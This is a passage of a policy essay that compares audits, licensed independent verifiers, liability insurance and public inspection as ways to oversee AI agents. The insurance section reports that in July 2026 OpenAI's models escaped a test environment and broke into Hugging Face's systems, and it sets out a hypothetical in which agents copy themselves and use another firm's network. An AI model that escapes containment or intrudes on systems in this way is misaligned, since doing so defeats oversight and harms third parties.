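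A company could also meet the December deadline with a weak auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might let its auditor examine every system that can reach the internet, while the other agrees a narrow scope that leaves out its riskiest agents. Customers who see two favourable reports may not notice the difference. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules on who may do them, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

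The auditor's role could also be defined badly. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand models and attacks, while assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. A rule that admitted only accountants would exclude many of the people who know how agents fail. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, so they could set minimum qualifications after seeing some early audits.

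Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents, that combines an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. Singapore announced an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms in October, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). A signatory could choose a firm with recognised credentials, although the accord does not require it to. Accreditation for testing agents also would not show that a firm can audit a developer's internal controls.

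The lack of a finishing date is easier to defend, because a serious first audit of a frontier developer could take months and a tight deadline would encourage auditors to check documents instead of systems. Still, the companies could have promised a first report by a date in 2027, even a partial one that listed what the auditor had not yet examined. Without such a date, a company can hire an auditor in December, delay access to its systems and remain in compliance. Some of the controls described in a slow audit may also no longer exist by the time it is finished.

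### Where a deployer's controls end

Even with better auditors and firmer dates, a deployer would control only its own agents. Singapore has begun to address third-party agents, according to Baker McKenzie's summary of the May update. A deployer can demand evidence from a supplier by contract, but the retailer has no contract with a shopper's anonymous agent.

Defenders of company-run controls can fairly answer that when a company limits its own agents, it protects other people too. If every deployer stopped its agents from entering systems without permission, far fewer outsiders would need protection. Anthropic's decision to suspend live internet access for its internal evaluations, for example, protects websites without requiring them to do anything.

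But the deployer chooses the limits, and it will watch most closely for its own losses. The retailer has every reason to catch an agent that refunds too much, while one that wrongly refuses refunds saves it money, at least until customers leave. No spending cap will detect those refusals, so the retailer would have to choose to sample refusals as well as payments.

A shopper whose valid claim was refused by the agent cannot find out whether the claim was valid. Under the accord, an auditor's reports go to the board committee, and none of the four commitments includes publishing them. If the retailer copied the whole arrangement, its directors might learn that the agent rejects one valid claim in twenty, but the shopper would still have only the agent's own statement that the refusal was correct.

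## The case for licensed private verifiers

The White House accord lets each company decide who is qualified to audit it. Supporters of licensed verifiers would give that decision to government. A public agency would state the safety results it wants, license private bodies to check for them, and withdraw the licence of any body that does the job badly.

### Regulatory markets and private governance

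Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out one version of this case in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that legislators lack the specialist knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules, while companies that regulate themselves don't answer to the public. Under their proposal, government would set the required results, such as a maximum accident rate, and require companies to buy regulatory services from a licensed private regulator of their choice. The private regulators would write the detailed requirements, check compliance and compete for customers.

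Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies, again authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers that opt in. In return, the law would protect a certified developer from tort liability (the duty to compensate people for harm) when customers misuse its models. This legal benefit would create the demand for verifiers that Hadfield and Clark would create by compulsion.

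Recent American bills call the private bodies independent verification organisations, or IVOs. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the model, describes a version closer to Ball's, with companies opting in to earn a trusted signal and more legal certainty.

### From licence to certificate

Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026), introduced in January, shows how the mechanism could work for agents, because it covered applications as well as models, and deployers as well as developers. The bill was meant to prevent personal injury and property damage. A wrongly refused refund is probably neither, so suppose the state had also included financial loss to consumers, and that the boot retailer wanted a certificate for its refund agent.

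A firm that wanted to become a verifier would send the Virginia Information Technologies Agency a plan listing each risk it meant to check. For each risk, the plan would propose a definition of acceptable risk, measurable targets, the data behind those targets and a method of testing. The agency would decide whether the plan was adequate and whether the firm was independent of the AI industry. If the plan dealt well with wrongful refusals but badly with data leaks, the licence would cover only refusals. Government would therefore approve a standard that a private applicant had written, which is a smaller role than Hadfield and Clark give it.

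The retailer would next choose among the licensed verifiers, each with its own tests and prices. The verifier would test the agent and examine the retailer's policies, risk monitoring, staff training and whistleblower protections. If the agent passed, the retailer could show shoppers that a licensed body had verified it. Some versions of the model add legal protection at this point, but Virginia's bill did not.

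The verifier would have to revoke the retailer's verification if the retailer missed its requirements, stopped cooperating with monitoring or failed to fix a problem. The agency would have to revoke the verifier's licence if the verifier lost its independence, if its methods became obsolete, or if a system it had verified caused material harm of the kind it was meant to prevent.

Revoking a verifier's license when an agent it certified causes harm gives the verifier a reason to care how agents behave after certification. But strict enforcement would penalize verifiers for certifying many agents. Suppose a careful verifier has certified 200 agents, each with a 1% chance of causing material harm in a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The bill let the agency give a verifier time to correct the problem instead of revoking its license,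 so the rule's effect would have depended heavily on how often the agency did that.

### Skill, speed and competition

Supporters expect private verifiers to attract people whom governments struggle to hire. Congress has recognised this difficulty. A federal draft from June 2026 would let the government's AI standards centre pay technical experts above the normal federal scale, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Licensing reduces the number of specialists that government needs, but an agency still needs some to judge whether an applicant's plan is good.

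Speed is a better argument. A legislature may take years to change a statute, while a verifier can add a test within days of learning about a new attack. Virginia's bill let verifiers update their benchmarks and audit methods after receiving a licence. It also obliged them to do so, because a verifier could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete.

Competition should improve the tests themselves. One verifier might pay people to write 500 refund disputes, while another builds software that simulates thousands of customers. If the software finds the same faults for half the price, its owner wins business and the other verifier has to improve. This works only if somebody can tell a cheaper test from a more lenient one. In most versions of the model, companies choose and pay their verifiers, so a company with a weak agent has a reason to prefer a lenient one. The licence is supposed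 to set a minimum standard of rigour that every verifier must meet.

### Virginia's scheme became a study

A Senate committee revised the Virginia bill on 28 January and kept the licensing scheme. On 4 February, the Senate Finance and Appropriations Committee proposed replacing the whole scheme with a study, and that version became law in April.

The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to evaluate whether a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs) is feasible, but does not itself license any. The commission must consider the size of the risks, whether measurable metrics exist, what other states do and what a framework would cost. It must assess whether licensing would work and which agency could run it only if it recommends a framework. The law set a deadline of 1 November 2026 for the report.

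LegiList's *SB 384* (2026), a page on a legislation-tracking site, can give the opposite impression because it marks the bill as enacted but still summarises it as creating a licensing framework.

California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, originally offered certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. Illinois will instead require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

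### The federal draft and the bill that followed

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would require frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO). The IVO would audit whether the developer followed its published safety framework and assess whether that framework was good enough. Audits would take place twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

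The draft would also have placed a three-year block on state laws aimed at the development of AI models. Tech Times reports that labour unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

The sponsors then moved its provisions on frontier developers into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced on 23 July. The new bill keeps licensed verifiers but requires far fewer companies to use them.

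| | June discussion draft | July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must retain an IVO | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue the previous year | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| How often it reports | Twice a year | At least every six months |
| Who licenses it | Director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |

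Smaller frontier developers that pass a lower threshold would need only an annual compliance audit by an outside party, which would not need a licence.

A verifier under the July bill would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't revise the findings first. The developer would publish a redacted copy within 30 days. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. A developer that broke the assessment rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The White House accord has no equivalent powers.

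Licensed private verifiers would take a long time to arrive. If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027, the Commerce Department would have until the end of June to write the licensing rules. Even if it licensed a capable verifier that same day, the largest developers would have until mid-2028 to retain one. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the bill does too little to establish the office this process depends on.

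LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November and promised the full text later.

### Too few buyers for verification

Fathom held a full-day workshop in Paris in February 2026 for supporters and potential verifiers. Hadfield gave the opening talk, two panels discussed testing and market incentives, and participants spent the afternoon simulating how regulators, developers, deployers and verifiers would work together. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* reports a consensus that AI needs competing private verifiers. Fathom promotes this model and convened the event, so the consensus is weak evidence that the model works. The problems participants identified are more informative, since Fathom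 had little reason to exaggerate them.

The market had not yet developed at any scale. Panellists said companies wanted too little independent assurance, mainly because the service was not well known, and venture capitalists hesitated to fund a business that hadn't shown it could grow. These problems reinforce each other. A retailer won't pay for a mark that shoppers don't recognise, and shoppers won't learn to recognise it if few retailers carry it. Legal protection or compulsion could break the cycle, which is why most versions of the model include one of them.

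The July bill would create demand by making verification compulsory, and Fathom (2026) welcomed it as the most complete federal framework so far for independent verification. But its thresholds may cover only a handful of customers. They could support a few specialist firms, but probably not the lively competition over methods that Hadfield and Clark have in mind.

The panellists also found existing tests inadequate. A typical evaluation uses a handful of prompts, but real failures can emerge after hundreds of exchanges, as the accumulated conversation changes how the model behaves. This matters especially for agents, which may work through a long task without anyone starting a new conversation. Evaluations also concentrate on harms that people already know how to measure.

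### What a certificate covers

An IVO could certify the model, the deployed product or the deployer's procedures, and each choice would tell the shopper something different.

A certificate for the model would be useful to every company that used the model, but it would not cover the retailer's $200 refund limit. Certifying the deployed product would mean testing the model together with its tools and permissions. The shopper most wants to know about the deployed product, but this certificate would apply to only one retailer's agent and would go out of date quickly. A certificate for the retailer's procedures would last longer, because companies change their approval rules less often than their software, but it would not show the shopper how often the agent wrongly refuses a claim.

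Virginia's original bill would have covered the product as well as the procedures around it, while the FRONTIER Act would have the verifier mostly assess a developer's procedures, and only against catastrophic risks, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of property damage. That includes a cyberattack by an agent acting without meaningful human oversight, but not a false tip to the police or a thousand unfair refunds. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) likewise advised that the June draft's requirements would not apply to most companies that use AI.

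Suppose a verifier certifies both the retailer's agent as a product and the retailer's procedures. On 1 March it confirms that the agent can't give away more than $200 without human approval, that the agent refuses fewer than 2% of valid claims, and that the retailer tests every change before release. The developer updates the model on the first of each month. On 15 April the retailer gives the agent a new tool that issues store credit, and nobody sets a limit on it. The retailer tests the change, but only on refunds to a card.

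| Date | Gives away at most $200 without approval | Refuses fewer than 2% of valid claims | Tests every change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March: certificate issued | True | Supported by tests | True |
| 1 April: model updated | True | Unknown | True |
| 15 April: store credit added | False | Unknown | True |

The update on 1 April doesn't make the claim about refusals false, and the new model may be fairer than the old one, but the tests that supported the claim were run on the old model. The update doesn't affect the $200 refund limit, because the limit is not part of the model. The new tool later makes the claim about the limit false, although the model doesn't change that day. The retailer's testing procedure works as certified throughout.

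A verifier could cheaply retest the refusal rate by having software run the test overnight after every update. If the updated agent handles 149 representative valid claims without wrongly refusing any, the verifier can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 2%, because an agent with a 2% rate would have only about a 5% chance of doing that. The store credit tool is harder to test, because someone first has to notice that the agent has a second way to give away money.

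The certificate could list the model version, tools and permissions that the verifier tested, and lapse when any of them changed. The retailer's agent would then lose its certificate every month unless the verifier retested it automatically. A deployer would probably find this irritating, but testing would no longer support a year-long certificate after the first month.

Neither bill goes that far. Virginia's bill would have required each verifier's plan to include rules for disclosing risks that arose from changes after verification. The FRONTIER Act requires a new report within seven days after the verifier decides that an earlier favourable finding is "no longer valid". If a developer made a dangerous change on 1 April and the verifier decided on 20 June that the finding was no longer valid, a report on 27 June would be on time, although the finding had been wrong for almost three months.

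The verifier also needs records made while the agent was running. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that without them, oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late. In the refund case, the September version of the software would not show when the store credit tool went live.

### Is "acceptable risk" too vague to test?

Critics can fairly object that a verifier can't test for an outcome that nobody has defined. The FRONTIER Act treats a developer's safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. If a model's benefits are worth $50 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, this definition, read literally, accepts any probability of catastrophe below 5%, which most people would find alarming. One verifier might estimate the probability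 at 0.1% and another at 10%, and there is no long record of similar catastrophes to show who is right.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) reports that it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and finds little agreement about which risks matter most or how they might arise.

Supporters of regulatory markets reply that the general wording is deliberate. Legislators state the aim, verifiers turn it into measurable targets, and government examines those targets before granting a licence. Virginia's original bill shows how this could work. It required an applicant to propose a number for acceptable risk, explain where the number came from and show how to measure it. A state could reject a target of 10% wrongful refusals and accept one of 2%.

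The reply is convincing for failures that happen often enough to count. It is much weaker for rare disasters, where a verifier can check that a developer has sensible precautions but can't measure whether they reduce the probability from 1% to 0.1%. The FRONTIER Act applies the model to catastrophic risk, where outcomes are hardest to measure, and leaves out the everyday failures of agents, which suit it better. Congress has reason to focus on rare disasters, which would do far more damage. But an assessment of catastrophic risk will depend heavily on the verifier's judgement, and the public should not read it as a measurement.

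### Legal protection for weak checks

Another worry about Ball's proposal is that victims could lose a legal claim and get nothing in return if the verifier's checks are poor. Suppose a criminal uses a certified developer's agent to empty a small company's bank account. Without the protection from lawsuits, the company could sue the developer, and a court would ask whether the developer's safeguards had been reasonable. With the protection, the company would depend on whatever the verifier had checked months earlier.

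Ball answers that the protection has limits. It covers misuse by customers, and a developer loses it by acting recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The private body can also withdraw it from a developer that breaks the rules, and government can revoke the licence of a body that ignores such breaches. These limits deal with serious misconduct better than with mediocre work. A developer that passed an easy test in good faith would keep its protection, and the victim would still go uncompensated. Legislators could reduce the problem by presuming that certified developers took reasonable care, but letting a victim rebut this by showing that the checks were inadequate.

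The FRONTIER Act's section on verification protects the verifier instead of the developer. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model it had assessed. The only exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, and the victim must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. If a verifier carelessly approved a model that then caused $2 billion in property damage, the owners could not recover anything from the verifier.

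There is a reasonable case for some immunity, because a single catastrophe could cost many times what a verifier owns, and few firms might accept the work without protection. The bill also replaces part of the threat of lawsuits with the threat of losing the licence. A verifier loses its licence if the models it has assessed don't reach acceptable levels of safety, unless it had identified the failure and recommended adequate fixes that the developer did not make. This gives the verifier a strong reason to document the problems it finds.

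But the threat of revocation works only if the government is willing to carry it out. If only two verifiers had licences, revoking one's licence would leave its customers with a single supplier of a service the law requires them to have. The agency would be tempted to give the failing verifier another chance. The bill requires an annual report on how many IVOs hold licences, whether they can meet demand and what keeps new firms out, so Congress would at least learn of the shortage.

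## The case for insurance and liability

A licensed verifier that approves a dangerous agent may eventually lose its licence, whereas an insurer that covers one has to pay for the damage. Supporters of insurance therefore think insurers would judge risk more honestly, and they would require AI companies to carry liability cover, which compensates people the companies harm.

### Money behind the assessment

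AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* presents required insurance as an alternative to licensed verifiers, which developers would usually choose and pay themselves. Spelled out, the argument for insurance runs as follows:

1. People harmed by an AI system can make the responsible company pay.
2. The company must carry insurance, so most of the cost falls on its insurer.
3. An insurer that underestimates the risk charges too little and loses its own money.
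4. The insurer therefore has a reason to examine the system honestly, both before it sets a price and while the policy runs.
5. Safer companies pay less, so every company has a reason to become safer.

An auditor earns the same fee whether or not the agent later causes harm, although a bad mistake may damage its reputation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that firms selling AI assurance have no financial stake in the risk they assess. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures agents and would benefit if others accepted this argument. Still, insurers do lose money if they underestimate risk, because they must pay the claims, or if they overestimate it, because overcharged customers can move to a rival.

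Insurance has to be compulsory because a company can't lose more than it owns. If a start-up with $5 million in assets causes $50 million of harm, its owners bear at most a tenth of the cost. An insurer that had promised to pay the full $50 million would have a reason to prevent the rest of the harm too. Compulsion also keeps careful companies insured. When insurers can't tell careful customers from careless ones, they charge both the same price, and the careful ones tend to stop buying insurance.

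### From harm to safeguard

Suppose an insurer covers retailers whose service agents can open customer files. Each retailer has a 2% chance per year of a leak that leads to a $500,000 claim, so the insurer expects to pay $10,000 per retailer each year. A safeguard that lets the agent open only the current customer's file costs the retailer $3,000 a year and halves the risk, saving the insurer $5,000. If the insurer takes $4,000 off the premium of a retailer that installs the safeguard, both are $1,000 better off. The insurer will want proof that the safeguard is running, and this approach is meant to produce that kind of verification.

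Now suppose that only one victim in five can show whose agent leaked the file. The insurer expects to pay $2,000 per retailer, and the safeguard saves it only $1,000, which is too little to fund a discount that would cover the safeguard's $3,000 cost. The retailers therefore do without it. Premiums fall as they would if the agents had become safer, although customers suffer as many leaks as before.

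When claims succeed, an insurer may pay for precautions that no single customer would buy. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects the neighbours, which doesn't benefit its owner but does benefit an insurer that covers most of the street.

### Who answers for an agent?

A victim also needs a rule for when a principal is liable for an agent's actions. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) draws on two bodies of work about human agents. The economic theory of principal-agent problems explains how delegation goes wrong, for instance when an agent knows something its principal doesn't. The common law of agency, which courts developed for people who act on behalf of others, provides principles for handling these problems.

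Suppose a shopper uses an AI agent to settle a dispute with a retailer over a pair of boots. She privately tells it to insist on cash, but it accepts store credit. If the agent were human, the deal might still bind her, provided she had led the retailer to believe the agent could settle the dispute. This doctrine, called apparent authority, protects counterparties who can't see private instructions.

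Applying the same law to AI is harder. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) summarises three difficulties that Kolt identified: it is hard to establish what an AI agent knows and should have disclosed, the limits of its discretion may be unclear, and it may breach its duty of loyalty by not acting in the principal's best interest. The paper also criticises this approach for relying heavily on the common law and leaving out other legal systems, such as civil law.

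An AI agent that exceeds its authority can't be made to pay damages, as a human agent might be, because it owns nothing and nobody can sue it. *How to Count AIs* proposes "algorithmic corporations", or A-corps, which humans would own and AI agents would run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and appear in court. The law would treat an action as the A-corp's only if it carried a digital certificate. The owner would give the certificate to a managing agent, which could pass limited permissions to others.

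If the shopper's agent acted through an A-corp, the retailer could check the certificate before agreeing to a refund. If the agent had lied about the state of the boots, the retailer could sue the A-corp and trace its owner.

*How to Count AIs* also proposes that the law should influence agents directly, which requires telling them apart. In its opening example, someone lets an agent speed up a slow home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models, and the home ends up using a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one chose to use the contractor's network.

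The article predicts that A-corps would sort agents into stable groups. Agents need money and computing power to pursue their goals, so the agents running an A-corp would share control only with agents that had the same goals. Badly run A-corps would go broke, and the threat of damages would restrain the survivors much as it restrains ordinary companies. The prediction is speculative because it assumes agents have lasting goals and plan to protect them.

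Tracing owners doesn't depend on that assumption, but it works better for contracts than for intrusions. An agent that breaks into a network doesn't need the law to recognise its action, so it has no reason to present a certificate. An A-corp holding $500 also can't pay a $50,000 claim. Its owners could be held responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm, but otherwise the victim would get $500. Requiring every A-corp to carry insurance would fix much of this problem, and insurers would then want to know which agents were running the A-corps they covered.

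### Harms that never become claims

Many losses are too small to pursue. If a retailer's agent wrongly refuses $60 refunds to 50,000 shoppers, they lose $3 million between them, but hardly any will hire a lawyer. Group lawsuits, where the law allows them, can recover some of these losses. Other victims, such as a customer who believes an agent's false explanation of the returns policy, never learn that they were harmed.

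Some victims know what happened but would lose in court. According to Noema, AI developers are generally liable under current law only if they failed to take well-established precautions that the victim can prove would have prevented the harm. A new technology has few well-established precautions. Strict liability, under which a developer pays whether or not it was careless, would allow more of these victims to bring claims.

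Contracts also limit what customers can recover when AI fails. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank paper that Fathom sponsored, reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to the fees a customer paid in the previous twelve months. A retailer that paid $20,000 in that period and lost $2 million because of a faulty model could usually recover no more than $20,000. OpenAI makes an exception for intellectual property claims.

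Near misses rarely produce claims, although they are often the best warning of a larger loss. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, without touching customer data. When CSIS described the incident, Hugging Face had asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions, and OpenAI had not agreed. Insurers also have little reason to study harms spread thinly across society, such as a gradual loss of trust in online reviews, because nobody can sue over them.

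### AIUC-1, a standard tied to insurance

AIUC ties insurance to verification by insuring agents only if they are certified under AIUC-1, its standard for the security, safety and reliability of agents. According to Resilient Cyber, whose author belongs to the standard's consortium, AIUC-1 includes more than 50 safeguards in six areas, an annual certificate and quarterly outside tests. Fieldguide (2026), an audit software company that holds the certificate, says the tests use thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents.

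AIUC-1 is unusually specific. To reduce invented answers, for example, it requires filters that check whether a source supports the agent's output, and citations that users can see. The agent must then pass an outside test. Trout and colleagues point out that ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, doesn't mention invented answers. AIUC revises AIUC-1 every quarter, which suits a fast-moving technology but requires certified companies to keep adapting. The standard doesn't cover controls at the companies that supply the underlying model or cloud services.

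AIUC and the AICPA, the accountants' body, announced their joint offering in October 2026. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It pairs AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination, in which an accounting firm reports on a company's general controls, such as security controls. A SOC 2 examination alone could show that the boot retailer manages staff passwords well but not test whether a customer can talk its agent into an improper refund.

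Accounting firms carry out SOC 2 examinations under the AICPA's rules, while AIUC accredits the auditors for AIUC-1. Schellman, the firm that Desai runs, was the first auditor it accredited. AIUC also writes the standard and sells the insurance. This arrangement could work well if AIUC pays the claims with its own money, because a lenient certificate would then cost it more than it earned. If other insurers carry most of the losses, AIUC has a weaker reason to be strict.

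Companies are adopting the AIUC-1 standard. For example, the finance software company BlackLine announced its certificate in November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). But neither AIUC nor independent researchers appear to have published evidence that certified agents cause fewer or smaller losses than uncertified ones.

The closest available figures are for AI in general. Trout and colleagues present an AIUC analysis estimating that incidents doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew about 4.5-fold a year. Incidents per unit of use would therefore have fallen by about 80% over the two years. They warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. They also find that the worst losses are growing, from a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented in 2022 to recent lawsuits over deaths.

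Insurance has a mixed record of reducing other risks. American malpractice insurers and anaesthetists pooled their claims data and worked out safer practices, and the insurers cut premiums by 15–25% for doctors who adopted them. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and Trout and colleagues credit the insurers with a large part of this decline.

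Cyber insurance is a less encouraging case. CSIS describes research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of security, and arguably financed criminals by reimbursing ransoms. The risks from agents resemble cyber risks more than those of anaesthesia, because they change within months and leave insurers little time to learn from old claims. Insurers may also prefer secrecy. Trout and colleagues acknowledge evidence that some have helped customers hide damaging information to avoid lawsuits.

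### How insurers treat AI now

Most insurers haven't decided how much to charge for covering agents' mistakes. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was "silent", meaning it came from older policies that neither mentioned AI nor priced its risks. In a survey of the Lloyd's insurance market, nearly half of respondents thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in a separate survey only one in five businesses reported having a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

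Many insurers are preparing to stop covering AI risks. According to CSIS, more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. W.R. Berkley's proposed wording excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover over a mere accusation. Insurers may not use every exclusion they file for. AIG obtained the option but said it had no current plans to exercise it. In July Verisk, which publishes standard policy wording, confirmed that it was drafting exclusions specifically for agents.

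Insurers struggle to price AI liability coverage partly because they can't see what they are covering. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* explains that a cyber insurer can scan a customer's internet connections from outside, but can't learn an agent's authority or approval limits that way. Customers also hesitate to share internal records that an insurer might later use to reject a claim.

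A small market for explicit AI cover is growing alongside the exclusions. CSIS describes several products:

| Insurer | What it covers | Limit or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system that performs below an agreed level | Needs a measurable target |
| Armilla AI | Poor performance, false output and regulatory violations | Up to $25 million |
| AIUC | Agents certified under AIUC-1 | Up to $50 million |
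| AXA XL | Data poisoning, infringement and breaches of EU AI law | Only companies that develop or deploy their own generative models |

The largest developers need far more cover. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in 2025, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. If a law required billions in cover today, insurers might therefore not sell it. But the insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some claims and a dedicated market will develop as it did for cyber risk.

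### One flaw and 10,000 claims

Correlated losses are a harder problem than inexperience. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, it can expect about 100 claims a year, costing $100 million. The standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), about 10 claims, so annual claims will total between roughly $90 million and $110 million in about two years out of three. If the insurer collects $130 million in premiums, claims will exceed them in fewer than one year in 500.

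Now suppose that all 10,000 customers use the same model and that the only danger is a flaw with a 1% yearly chance of striking all of them at once. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one. Ignoring interest, it would need to save all $130 million of its yearly premiums for 77 years to cover the bad year, and the flaw is more likely than not to strike before then.

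Selling more policies increases the insurer's exposure to a shared flaw. If losses are independent, doubling the number of policies to 20,000 doubles the average bill but raises the standard deviation only from about $10 million to $14 million. If the insured agents share a flaw, a bad year costs $20 billion.

The actual risk lies between these extremes. If a tenth of each policy's risk came from the shared flaw, the disaster would happen once in 1,000 years on average instead of once in 100, but it would still cost about $10 billion. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. They add that each supplier offers several families of models and that most application developers keep a rival supplier's model as a backup. A backup helps when a model stops working, but much less when the model keeps running and gives plausible wrong answers,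 because nobody knows to switch.

Insurers already cover hurricanes, which, like a flaw in an AI model, can damage many customers at once. But *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) points out that a hurricane is an outside event whose losses scale with its measurable intensity. A flaw in a model may have no obvious starting point and no measure of intensity comparable to wind speed.

### Caps, pools and state backstops

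The simplest way to keep insurers solvent is to cap what each policy pays. A limit of $100,000 would reduce the insurer's loss in a bad year from $10 billion to $1 billion, but victims or deployers would bear the other $9 billion. The insurer would also have only a tenth as much to lose by missing the flaw, which would remove much of the incentive that was supposed to make it an honest assessor.

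An insurer can instead exclude losses that start with the model's supplier, as Trout and colleagues recommend for now. They note that the insurer would need logs that trace an error to its source to enforce this exclusion. With this exclusion, the boot retailer would have no cover for a fault it could neither inspect nor repair.

A pool would make developers share the loss. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a plan to make AI companies partly responsible for one another's catastrophic failures, which might lead them to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each member would then have a reason to monitor the others. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators began inspecting one another's plants, with lower premiums for good results, and serious incidents declined sharply. If ten AI developers split the $10 billion loss equally, each would owe $1 billion. The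 largest might be able to pay that, but they would have to let rivals examine their systems.

Outside investors could also put up the money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers receive regular payments but can lose their investment if a defined disaster occurs. The money would already be set aside, so payment wouldn't depend on an insurer staying solvent after the disaster. But the bond has to define the disaster precisely, which is hard to do for a flaw that nobody has seen yet.

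For the largest losses, CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop modelled on American nuclear law. Private insurance would pay first, then an industry fund, and the government would pay only when both ran out. CSIS cites a sketch by Trout and colleagues with about $500 million in the private layer and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. Losses from the $10 billion flaw would fall within those two layers, so taxpayers would pay nothing.

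This is better than a free government guarantee, which would let developers take risks at public expense. Trout (2024) would go further and require developers of models above a certain scale to join a state scheme, where they would pay for the government's protection according to the risk each created. To set those prices, the government would need its own examiners with enough access and expertise to judge how dangerous each developer's models are.

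## The case for a public inspector

Insurers and auditors usually see only what their customers agree to show them. Supporters of public inspection argue that only a public authority can compel a company to hand over evidence, protect employees who report a danger, and order an agent to stop.

### Powers that contracts can't supply

After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face had to ask OpenAI for a log of the agents' actions. A public inspector with the right powers could demand that log, along with records from the cloud provider and from anyone whose tools the agents used. A court can also order disclosure, but usually only after someone has paid lawyers to start a case.

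Sometimes only an employee knows that a company ignored a warning. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits developers of frontier models from preventing certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, or punishing those who do. If an employee shows that the report probably contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A private auditor can promise confidentiality but can't give anyone that advantage in court. The protection covers only employees whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in the billing department who found evidence of such a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

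The power to order a stop matters most when a deployer profits from an agent that harms third parties. An insurer can cancel its policy and a verifier can withdraw its certificate, but the deployer may keep running the agent without insurance or certification.

### Four public functions

A public authority could do four separate jobs:

- **Setting standards**, such as a rule that an agent may not use a password that nobody gave it.
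- **Inspecting** agents before and during use, to see whether companies follow the standards.
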